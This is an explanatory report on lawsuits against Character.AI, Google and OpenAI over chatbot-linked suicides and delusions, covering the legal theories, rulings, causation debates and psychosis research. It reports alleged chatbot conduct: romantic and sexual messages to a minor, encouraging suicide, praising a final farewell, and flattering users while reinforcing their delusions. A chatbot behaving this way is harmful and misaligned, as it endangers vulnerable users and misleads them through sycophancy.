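# Criticisms of the Tech Justice Law Project's chatbot harm litigation

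## What are the lawsuits, and where do they stand?

Tech Justice Law (TJL), formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, is a US litigation and advocacy organisation that sues technology companies over harm from their products. Meetali Jain, a lawyer, founded and directs it. Since 2024 TJL has represented families and users who blame chatbots for suicides, delusions and other injuries. The main defendants are Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters; Google, which the plaintiffs accuse of helping to develop and finance that app; and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The families' suits against Character.AI ended in a settlement. The suits against OpenAI are at an early stage in a California court, and none appears to have reached a jury.

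In an interview for The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'Social media on steroids'* (2026), Jain estimated that 250 people had contacted her organisation since May 2024 about harm they attribute to chatbots. Roughly 80% were men. They described self-harm, emotional dependency, lost sleep and what the press often calls "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. Jain prefers the term "AI-facilitated delusions". Her figure covers only people who sought out a lawyer, so it can't be used to estimate how common such harm is among chatbot users.

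TJL usually files with the Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC), a Seattle firm founded in 2021 and known for suing social media companies. Both treat software as a product whose maker is liable for a dangerous design, as injury lawyers have long treated cars and medicines. TJL has also worked with Edelson PC, the Lanier Law Firm, Susman Godfrey and McKool Smith on some cases. These partnerships make it easy to credit TJL with suits it had no part in, since Edelson has also brought several AI cases on its own.

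### The Garcia complaint

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14, after months of talking with characters on Character.AI. He believed he was in love with one of them, a persona modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. According to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, Tech Justice Law's own account of the case, his compulsion to use the app made him lose sleep, caused problems at school and isolated him. The characters sent him romantic messages and groomed him sexually. When he wrote about suicide, the app's safeguards failed, and shortly before he died, a character told him to "come home" to her.

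In October 2024, TJL and SMVLC sued Character Technologies, its co-founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in federal court in Florida on behalf of his parents. TJL calls the suit the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company.

### What the plaintiffs claim

*Garcia* and the later suits rely only on established theories from ordinary injury and consumer law. The premise behind this approach, set out in Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety*, is that conduct that would be illegal or dangerous if a human did it should still carry liability when software does it.

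**Negligence** means that a company failed to take reasonable care and harmed someone as a result. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI, for instance, of releasing a version of ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing.

**Design defect** belongs to strict product liability, under which a plaintiff need not prove carelessness. It is enough to show that the design made the product unreasonably dangerous and that this caused the injury. The flaw must lie in the design itself, as opposed to a fault in one copy. In the petition that led to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), TJL and SMVLC listed the features of ChatGPT they object to:

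- a memory that stores intimate details from one conversation to the next
- mannerisms that imitate human empathy
- sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them
- a push to keep each conversation going
- availability at every hour, which can crowd out human company

Strict product liability applies only to products, and OpenAI has resisted calling ChatGPT one. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) pointed out that the company's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service".

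Under a **failure to warn** claim, a company can be liable even for a product with an acceptable design if it knew of a hazard in foreseeable use and did not tell users, or the parents of young users, about it.

**Wrongful death** is the claim relatives bring for their own loss. A survival claim, which usually accompanies it, continues the case the dead person could have brought. For either claim, the family must still prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong.

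**Consumer deception** claims are brought under state statutes against unfair or misleading business practices. The *Garcia* plaintiffs used Florida's statute, and the plaintiffs suing OpenAI use California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows court orders and refunds but not damages.

Four of the suits against OpenAI also cite the California crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one of the four adds manslaughter. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety statute counts as evidence of carelessness. The claims are still civil, so a plaintiff who wins one receives money and the defendant is not convicted of a crime.

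### The Garcia ruling and the settlement

The defendants in *Garcia* filed a motion to dismiss, arguing that the complaint stated no valid claim even if its factual allegations were true. On 21 May 2025, US District Judge Anne Conway denied most of the motion. She let the product liability and negligence claims go forward, treating the app as a product so far as the claims concerned its design features, and declined at that stage to hold that chatbot output is speech. Google and the two co-founders remained defendants, as Tech Justice Law stressed in its statement on the order. Futurism reported that Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

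A judge deciding such a motion assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy, without hearing witnesses or weighing evidence. Conway therefore did not find that Character.AI caused Sewell's death, that its design was defective or that Google knew of any danger. Her order allowed the plaintiffs to proceed to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The defendants could then have asked for judgment on the evidence before any jury heard the case. The order does not bind other courts, so a California state judge may find the Florida federal judge's reasoning persuasive or ignore it.

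TJL's account of the ruling goes further than the ruling did. TJL writes on its case page that Conway "correctly concluded" that chatbot outputs lack the human intent that speech requires. Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* called her treatment of the question a "punt".

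Character Technologies and Google wanted to appeal the order immediately. Appeals in US federal courts normally wait until a case is over, so the companies needed permission, and Conway refused it in July 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the companies won the appeal, and that the appeals court could not review her holding without analysing the plaintiffs' factual allegations.

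There was no appeal because the parties settled. Clay Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, wrote in February that news had broken in January of likely settlements in *Garcia*, a second suit called *Montoya* and others. He listed the defendants likely to settle as Character Technologies, its co-founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. By July 2026, a Character.AI spokesperson was telling The Bureau of Investigative Journalism of "a comprehensive settlement of all claims" in the families' lawsuits over alleged injuries to minors. TJL and SMVLC had six such cases between them in late 2025. Because a settlement does not decide who was right, the only ruling in *Garcia* on the main legal questions is one trial judge's, made at the earliest stage of the case.

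### The suits against OpenAI

TJL began preparing a case against OpenAI in the summer of 2025, using what it had learned from the Character.AI litigation. On 26 August 2025, TJL and Edelson filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco for the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT. OpenAI disputes the parents' account of what caused his death. TJL had left the case by mid-November, and Edelson has handled it since.

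On 6 November 2025 TJL and SMVLC filed seven more suits in California, with the Lanier Law Firm joining them in *Shamblin*. Four concern deaths. In the other three, the plaintiffs survived what Tech Justice Law describes as delusional disorders, whose consequences included involuntary commitment, damaged reputations and debt. Like *Raine*, all seven concern harm that arose in or after April 2025 and involve GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

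| Case | Person harmed | Alleged harm | County of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Raine* | Adam Raine, 16 | Death by suicide | San Francisco |
| *Lacey* | Amaurie Lacey, 17 | Death by suicide | San Francisco |
| *Shamblin* | Zane Shamblin, 23 | Death by suicide | Los Angeles |
| *Enneking* | Joshua Enneking, 26 | Death by suicide | San Francisco |
| *Fox* | Joe Ceccanti, 48 | Delusions, death by suicide | Los Angeles |
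| *Irwin* | Jacob Irwin, 30 | Delusions, suicidal thoughts | San Francisco |
| *Madden* | Hannah Madden, 32 | Delusions, suicidal thoughts | Los Angeles |
| *Brooks* | Allan Brooks, 48 | Delusions | Los Angeles |

These details come from the plaintiffs' side. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, shared the firms' petition but cautioned that it is "a partisan presentation". The petition is also a little careless, as one passage gives Enneking's age as 32.

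The firms filed that petition on 14 November 2025 to bring all eight cases before one judge, a process California calls coordination. It lets a single judge manage the evidence and legal motions for similar suits from different counties, so that the same witnesses don't have to testify repeatedly. The firms expected to question at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, and the court does not have to try the cases together.

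OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in another Edelson case. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February 2026 and added four suits filed in the meantime (*First County Bank*, *DeCruise*, *Jacquez* and *Gray*), bringing the total to twelve. The proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, no. JCCP 5431. Murphy also paused the cases until a permanent judge took them over, and barred further steps on demurrers (California's term for motions to dismiss) during the pause.

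In June 2026, TJL, SMVLC and Susman Godfrey sued on behalf of a mother whose child had threatened suicide in conversations with ChatGPT. In July, TJL and SMVLC sued on behalf of Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits. TJL and SMVLC brought *Habib*, which concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide. TJL and McKool Smith brought *Hill* and *Works* on behalf of two adults who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT left them psychotic. Both are now recovering.

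In a fourth October suit, *Gates v. OpenAI*, a man alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of his wife, who he says tried to kill him. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, listed it on 18 October as filed on 14 October, so the early November date in Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) must be wrong. Bernard and Hendrix counted a dozen previous TJL complaints against OpenAI in California, which brings the total to sixteen, presumably including *Raine*.

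### Similar suits by other lawyers

Edelson brought *First County Bank* over the death of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Another firm, Hagens Berman, sued in federal court on behalf of Soelberg's estate in *Lyons*. Daily Journal (2026) reported that the federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause *Lyons* for the state proceedings. TJL is not counsel in either case.

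Edelson has also sued OpenAI over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, accusing the company of failing to alert the police. Edelson PC (2026) says on its website that it filed the first AI wrongful death lawsuit. That can be true only of suits against OpenAI, since TJL and SMVLC filed *Garcia* ten months before *Raine*. Nine state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI on behalf of their states, independently of TJL.

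### Status in December 2026

The latest known step in the coordinated cases came on 4 August 2026, when Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees them, approved a leadership structure for the plaintiffs' lawyers: four co-lead counsel, one liaison and a steering committee of six. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he warned them to work together without "undue disagreement or delay" and said he would change the team if they did not. It also lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. The Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* counts 19 coordinated suits, but that count predates the October filings, which TJL expects to join them.

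No demurrer ruling, trial date or settlement in these cases appears to be public as of early December 2026. If there has been no demurrer ruling, the plaintiffs' theories have not yet passed even the limited test of whether their claims can proceed in California, which they mostly passed in Florida.

Critics raise four main objections. In its answer to the *Raine* complaint, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death, and Calvert observes that many factors influence any suicide. Some psychiatrists and researchers doubt that "AI psychosis" is a well-founded idea. Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that liability would punish speech protected by the First Amendment, and Calvert also views chatbot output as protected speech. Writers on technology policy object that lawsuits are a poor way to make rules. Most of these critics criticize the suits, the legal theories or Conway's ruling,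 and few mention TJL.

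## Can it be shown that a chatbot caused a suicide or a delusion?

It may be possible in some cases to show that a chatbot caused a suicide or a delusion, but no plaintiff appears to have done so at trial yet. Proof in a suicide case depends almost entirely on the records of the individual death, because the available statistics on chatbot users can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the risk. For delusions, there is reasonable evidence that chatbots can worsen an existing condition, but very little that they can cause one in a healthy person.

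### What the law asks for

A plaintiff must show that general causation and specific causation are each more likely than not. General causation is whether something can cause a kind of harm, such as whether a drug can cause strokes. Specific causation is whether the drug caused a particular person's stroke, which might have happened anyway.

California, where the suits against OpenAI are pending, uses a "substantial factor" test for causation, which requires that the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. A death can have several legal causes, but conduct ordinarily doesn't count as one if the same harm would have happened without it. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian cites the state Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* for this test and expects causation to decide the negligence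 and wrongful death claims.

Courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, a later and independent decision that breaks the chain of causation between the defendant's conduct and the death. They made exceptions, mainly when a hospital or jail had custody of the person, or when the defendant's wrong left the person unable to resist the impulse to commit suicide.

### The critics' case on suicide

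The technology blog Techdirt has published several essays against blaming chatbots for suicides. The essays address the lawsuits and press coverage in general and do not single out TJL, though one discusses *Garcia* at length.

Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that if specialists can't see a suicide coming in their own patients, nobody should be confident about blaming a chatbot afterwards. Igor Galynker, who directs a suicide prevention laboratory at Mount Sinai in New York, has lost three patients to suicide in nearly 40 years as a psychiatrist, and none had told him they intended to harm themselves. In one literature review, about half of the people who died by suicide had denied any such intent in the preceding week or month. Blaming a chatbot also assumes that the person's hopelessness would have lifted if the chatbot had answered differently, and the article sees no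 evidence for that. It suggests that grieving families are tempted to make this assumption because it gives them someone to sue.

This is a good argument against confidence, but an event that could not have been predicted can still be explained afterward, as investigators often do with fires. Galynker's patients also kept their intentions to themselves, whereas several complaints describe users who plainly told the chatbot what they were thinking of doing.

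Four legal scholars, Kevin Frazier, Brian Frye, Michael Goodyear and Jess Miers, apply the argument to Sewell Setzer in Techdirt's *Human Problems*. They write that suicide has no single cause and that Sewell had many of the known risk factors: anxiety and depression, withdrawal from teachers and peers, severe lack of sleep, and a gun in the home. They accept that a claim might sometimes meet the first legal test, that the harm would not have occurred without the chatbot. But they expect most claims to fail the second test, proximate cause, which requires a connection close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. They think this connection is usually too weak because so many other things influence a suicide.

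Some items on their list are disputed, though. According to the complaint, as summarised in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and then became withdrawn, left the school basketball team and did worse in class. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media, not knowing that he used Character.AI. If that chronology is correct, the symptoms may be part of how the app harmed him rather than a separate explanation for his death. This doesn't apply to the gun, since nobody blames the app for its presence.

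OpenAI makes a more specific version of the argument in its answer to the *Raine* complaint, pointing to suicidal thoughts that began before Adam Raine used ChatGPT. In a passage Calvert quotes, it also says ChatGPT refused many of his queries about self-harm and directed him to crisis lines or trusted people "more than 100 times". Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, which mainly criticises a television segment by the comedian John Oliver, adds that Adam reportedly sought help elsewhere first and got around several of ChatGPT's protections.

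His earlier suicidal thoughts are the strongest part of this defence, because they make it more plausible that he would have died anyway. The referrals are evidence that OpenAI took precautions, but they also suggest that its software detected a boy in danger more than 100 times and went on talking to him.

### Why a count of deaths proves little

Even with no effect from chatbots at all, many of their users would die by suicide. Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives OpenAI's October 2025 figure of more than 800 million weekly users. Suppose they die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, a round number close to the World Health Organization's global estimate. Then:

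800,000,000 × 10 ÷ 100,000 = 80,000 deaths a year

That is about 220 a day. The true figure depends on users' ages and countries, but on any realistic assumption it would be in the tens of thousands a year. A thousand lawsuits over deaths in one year would cover little more than 1% of that total.

Many of these people would also have mentioned suicide to ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". So even a long list of people who discussed suicide with ChatGPT and then died would not show that the chatbot had influenced them. To show that, researchers would need to compare the suicide rate of users with that of similar people who don't use chatbots.

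The same arithmetic prevents OpenAI from inferring that its product is harmless. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by 1%, there would be 800 more or 800 fewer deaths a year, and nobody could detect the difference by counting. The *Serious Discussion* essay gives some reason to think that chatbots have benefits: in one survey, more than 90% of the young people who had turned to them for mental health support found them helpful, and 30 users of the companion app Replika reported that it had saved their lives. Self-reports like these are weak evidence, and even a net benefit would not defeat an individual claim, since a medicine that saves thousands of patients can still kill one.

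### What the chat logs can add

A base rate can be used to estimate how many deaths to expect, but not to explain why a particular person died. For that, the plaintiffs rely mainly on the chat logs, which are more detailed than the evidence left by most suicides, where investigators have to reconstruct the person's last weeks from memories and a few messages. A chat log can show when the user first mentioned suicide, who raised the subject, whether a plan existed before the chatbot discussed it, and what the chatbot replied. According to the complaint in *Raine*, Adam worried that his parents would blame themselves, and ChatGPT answered that he did not owe them survival. The complaint in *Shamblin*, one of TJL's cases, alleges that ChatGPT responded to Zane Shamblin's final messages with a farewell that praised him.

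These replies are much better evidence of causation than the fact that someone used ChatGPT and then died. They still don't show what would have happened without them, and the public has mostly seen the passages that the plaintiffs' lawyers chose. OpenAI will presumably point the jury to the others.

The rule on multiple causes helps the plaintiffs because they don't have to deny that Adam was already suicidal or that Sewell had access to a gun. They only have to persuade a jury that the chatbot contributed substantially and that the death probably would not have happened without it. The Techdirt essays are more persuasive against the claim that a chatbot was *the* cause of a suicide than against this narrower claim.

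*Habib* looks designed to avoid the dispute over earlier illness. According to Tech Justice Law, Mathias Habib had no history of mental health problems. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations over three months and convinced him that living meant suffering and dying would free him. Police investigators found nothing in his family or emotional life to explain his death. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. One of Mathias's paintings has a message on the back about how "the flourishing mind suffers".

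If the logs confirm this, *Habib* may be the strongest of the suicide cases on causation, because the boy would have described his despair in the chatbot's vocabulary. But the lack of a known history does not prove that he was healthy. Galynker's experience suggests that people can hide their distress even from a psychiatrist, so a police search that finds no other cause does not rule one out.

### The duty finding in Garcia

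The defendants in *Garcia* argued that they owed Sewell no duty of care because they had no special relationship with him. Under Florida law, a defendant who owes no duty is not liable for another person's suicide. A hospital, for example, takes on a duty when it takes custody of a patient. Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, conceded that the companies never had custody of him. She argued that their control over the app was enough, but Judge Conway replied that she had cited no authority for this.

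Conway found a duty on a different ground. In Florida, anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, has a duty to reduce it or take precautions. The complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew of such risks. It alleged, for example, that Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's text. Conway concluded that by releasing the app the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

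This weakens the intervening act defence, because a later act generally breaks the chain of causation only if it was unforeseeable, but it does not establish causation. Conway was deciding whether the defendants owed a duty of care, and she had to assume the alleged facts were true. A general risk of harm is also easier to foresee than a particular boy's suicide. She was similarly lenient on the failure to warn claim. The defendants wanted Garcia to show a history of heeding warnings or restricting her son's technology, but Conway accepted her allegation that she would have kept him off the app if she had known the dangers. A jury could have disbelieved that allegation.

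### The K.G.M. verdict

The closest thing to a jury test of causation is *K.G.M.*, a social media case. The plaintiff, a young woman, sued Meta (the owner of Instagram), Google's YouTube and others in Los Angeles, blaming the design of their platforms for her addiction, anxiety and depression. TJL's co-counsel in the chatbot cases are known for suits of this type.

Before trial, the companies argued that K.G.M. could not prove causation. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court disagreed in *P.F. v. Meta Platforms* (2025). K.G.M. had testified that features such as autoplay contributed to her addiction, and an expert witness was prepared to say that such features can cause the kinds of harm she described. Kuhl agreed with Google that the causation issues were "undeniably complex" and left them to the jury.

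In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026) puts the award at $6 million. California allows damages for negligence only if the defendant's carelessness was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's injury, so the jurors must have accepted causation. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that they did not consider strict product liability because the court had already ruled that the platforms were services.

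It is encouraging for TJL that a California court let jurors decide a contested question about technology and mental health, but the evidence from that case may not carry over to the chatbot cases. K.G.M. was alive, so she could describe what the apps did to her, and the jury did not have to decide whether a suicide broke the chain of causation. She also argued that endless scrolling and autoplay did harm regardless of what she was watching. In the chatbot cases, the harm is much harder to separate from the words on the screen, and an expert on scrolling can't say much about those words. The verdict doesn't bind the judge or jurors in any other case.

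### Is "AI psychosis" real?

In the delusion cases, even general causation is in dispute, meaning whether a chatbot can cause psychosis at all. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, or false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them. Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin whom TJL represents, came to believe that he had discovered how to bend time. Jain told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that Irwin repeatedly doubted this and that ChatGPT repeatedly reassured him, telling him he had surpassed Galileo, Turing and Einstein. He was later held in medical and psychiatric facilities several times against his will. A sceptic would ask whether ChatGPT made Irwin ill or whether he was becoming ill anyway while he was using it.

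John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, expected a wave of patients after reading the news reports and never saw one. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he warned that press accounts may leave out a family history of schizophrenia and that the label now covers any case with AI in it. His criticism is of the label and the coverage, not of the lawsuits. With two co-authors, he has proposed replacing it with four roles a chatbot can play:

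- **Catalyst:** it triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it.
- **Amplifier:** it worsens symptoms that already exist.
- **Co-author:** it helps to develop a delusional story and encourages the user to act on it.
- **Object:** the delusion is about the chatbot, for example that it has supernatural powers.

Torous thinks that the catalyst role is "very rare" and the other three are more common.

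Another problem is reverse causation. Jain describes clients who used chatbots for up to 16 hours a day at the peak of their delusions, but such heavy use could as easily be a symptom of psychosis as a cause. Joe Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist interviewed by Allen Frances, expects this to be the companies' first defence and compares it to the long argument over cannabis and psychosis. Frances strongly supports the litigation, so he is unlikely to exaggerate the difficulty.

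Delusions of this kind are not new. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients in earlier decades believed that radio or television was sending them messages. The comparison is limited because a chatbot, unlike a television, answers the user and may agree with the delusion.

Until recently the published evidence was mostly theory and single cases. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual. In one case report, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she was communicating with someone who had died. Her case makes it plausible that the chatbot was a catalyst, but it can't show that she would have stayed well without it. The roughly 250 people who contacted Jain's organisation don't provide that evidence either,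 because they selected themselves.

### Evidence from patient records

Two hospital studies are more systematic. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for terms such as "ChatGPT", and three raters read the notes of patients with psychosis. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reported that they classified 28 of 215,712 mental health patients, or 0.013%, as having AI psychosis. The chatbot was an amplifier in 64% of these cases and rarely a catalyst. The preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, also describes 17 patients whose chatbot use was neutral and another 28 who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it.

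Sceptics can fairly cite this as evidence that the problem is rare in clinics, but it is not an estimate of the risk to users. The researchers could find only cases in which a clinician had asked about chatbots and written down the answer, and most of the 215,712 patients did not have psychosis to begin with.

Two of the Vanderbilt findings help the plaintiffs somewhat. Among the 28, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those with AI-related delusions but no recorded use. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in the early stages are looking for an explanation of their strange experiences, and a chatbot supplies one. Also, 24 of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, the notably sycophantic OpenAI model at issue in most of TJL's suits. That period covers a little over half of the study, so about 16 cases would have fallen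 in it if they had been spread evenly. But the number of chatbot users also grew, and clinicians had more reason to ask about chatbot use, so the timing is only suggestive.

In the second study, Danish researchers searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, from September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that they found 38 patients whose illness chatbot use seemed to have made worse, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Everyone in the sample was already a psychiatric patient, so the study could hardly detect a chatbot making a healthy person ill. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, acknowledged in The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?* that causality needs more research.

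### Evidence from the chatbots' replies

Experiments can test how a chatbot responds to a delusional user, but not how the response affects that person. Elaine Shen and colleagues gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements typical of psychosis and 79 neutral ones of similar length, and two clinicians rated the 474 replies. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reported that for the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times higher with the psychotic statements than with the neutral ones. For a paid version of the newer GPT-5, they were nine times higher. Chatbots seem to do the same in real conversations. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) described an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. Because the users were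 already delusional, the analysis can't show how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users, about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT made ill, and without a comparison group nobody can say whether the rate is higher than expected. OpenAI's test results are more useful to the plaintiffs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to reduce poor responses by 65–80%. On prompts related to psychosis, compliance with OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. So the earlier version broke the company's rules on most of these prompts, and a large improvement was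 feasible.

None of these studies compares how often psychosis begins among chatbot users and among similar people who don't use chatbots. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that the evidence "cannot establish that chatbot interaction causes or exacerbates psychosis". That is correct, but chatbots probably do aggravate some cases of psychosis. They demonstrably endorse delusions, which psychiatrists consider harmful, and clinicians at two large health systems have recorded patients who seemed to get worse.

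Plaintiffs may only need to show that a chatbot worsened an existing condition. Injury law generally makes a defendant pay for the worsening, though not for the condition itself, so a finding that chatbots are usually amplifiers would reduce the value of many claims without defeating them. Jain's preferred term, "AI-facilitated delusions", fits this more modest theory. But her organisation said in its October 2026 announcement that the plaintiffs in *Hill* and *Works* suffered "AI-induced psychosis", which implies that the chatbot was a catalyst and is much harder to prove.

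The most important evidence in Irwin's case will probably be his medical history and the order of events in his chat logs. If the idea about time first appeared in ChatGPT's replies, when he was sleeping and working normally, his lawyers can argue that the chatbot led him into the delusion. If he arrived with the idea after several sleepless nights, they will have to argue that the chatbot made him worse. His reported doubts would help in either case, since they suggest he was still open to being told he was wrong.

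## Would liability for chatbot output punish protected speech?

Liability would probably punish protected speech in only some of these cases. If courts treat chatbot output as speech, claims based on what a chatbot told someone will be hard to win, while claims about missing age checks or warnings should mostly survive. No court appears to have decided whether chatbot output is speech. Judge Conway left the question open in *Garcia*, though TJL announced that she had settled it.

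### The objection

The First Amendment restrains the government, and a damages award counts as government action because a court imposes it under state law. Character Technologies therefore raised free speech as a defence to every claim in *Garcia*. It argued, in a passage Futurism quotes, that the Constitution protects "allegedly harmful speech, including speech allegedly resulting in suicide".

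Sewell Setzer and the chatbot exchanged only words. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, argued in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that the central question in the case is whether those words caused harm, even though the plaintiffs frame it as a case about a defective product.

US courts have usually refused to hold artists and publishers liable for what people do after hearing or reading their work. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court threw out a suit over a 19-year-old who killed himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected claims that video games, a film and websites had led a 14-year-old to shoot his schoolmates. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court held that the ideas in a book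 are not a product, so the publisher was not liable for them.

The objection also relies on users' right to receive speech. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, but the right to receive speech can exist even when the source has none. For example, Americans have a right to receive propaganda from a foreign government, whether or not that government has a right to send it.

Finally, fear of damages could make companies suppress lawful conversation, which lawyers call a chilling effect. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't tell which conversation will precede a suicide, so its safest policy is to avoid the subject of suicide. That would affect novelists, philosophy students, and suicidal people who want to talk to something that won't end the conversation. WUFT (2025) reported that the developers' lawyers warned of a chilling effect on the AI industry. Harm to the industry is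 a weaker objection, since a company can lose money without anyone losing the chance to speak or listen. The risk to users is plausible, but its size is unknown, and some of the suppressed output would be what the plaintiffs want suppressed.

### How far the critics go

These critics criticize Conway's ruling or liability for speech in general rather than TJL. They disagree about how much of the litigation the First Amendment should stop.

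The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, makes the argument that would block the most claims. In June 2025 it submitted a brief supporting Character Technologies' request for an immediate appeal, but Judge Conway denied the request. FIRE (2025) argued that chatbot output carries the expression of both the developers who train the model and the users who prompt it. It regards the lawsuit as a threat to speech because courts don't generally hold people liable when someone reacts badly to their ideas. It cites *Zamora*, a 1979 case in which a Florida federal court refused to hold broadcasters responsible for a boy's alleged addiction to television violence.

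Two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), supported the same request on narrower grounds. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) describes the human choices behind a chatbot's output. Developers select the training data, write instructions about which topics to avoid, and hire people to grade draft replies. But the groups took no position on who should win *Garcia* and accepted that chatbots may sometimes give rise to liability. EFF asks only that any regulation be tailored to the harm. The groups mainly fear censorship by legislators. CDT's Becca Branum told Bloomberg Government that without protection for output, a government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders.

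Calvert relies mostly on users' right to receive output and worries that a ruling against that right would deter companies from developing generative AI. Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, another think tank, reaches a similar conclusion in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), arguing that output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide what AI may tell people.

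Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objects to letting juries decide whether speech is unreasonable. He told Bloomberg Government that *Romeo and Juliet* makes teenage suicide romantic, and that no jury should be able to call that unreasonable because a tiny fraction of the audience might imitate it. His argument is persuasive for fiction offered to the public, but less so for a chatbot's reply to one person who has just described a plan to die.

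Jane Bambauer, a law professor in Florida, is the critic whose position is closest to the plaintiffs'. In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, she rejects the argument that chatbot output isn't speech because it gives users what they want. A studio that makes a superhero film purely to please paying audiences has still produced speech. But she writes that Conway's decision to limit the product claims to design "seems correct". A court could therefore accept Bambauer's view of speech and still let much of TJL's product theory proceed.

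### What Conway decided about speech

Conway held that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights as listeners, comparing the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a ban on sales to young men. But those rights would matter only if the chatbot's output was speech.

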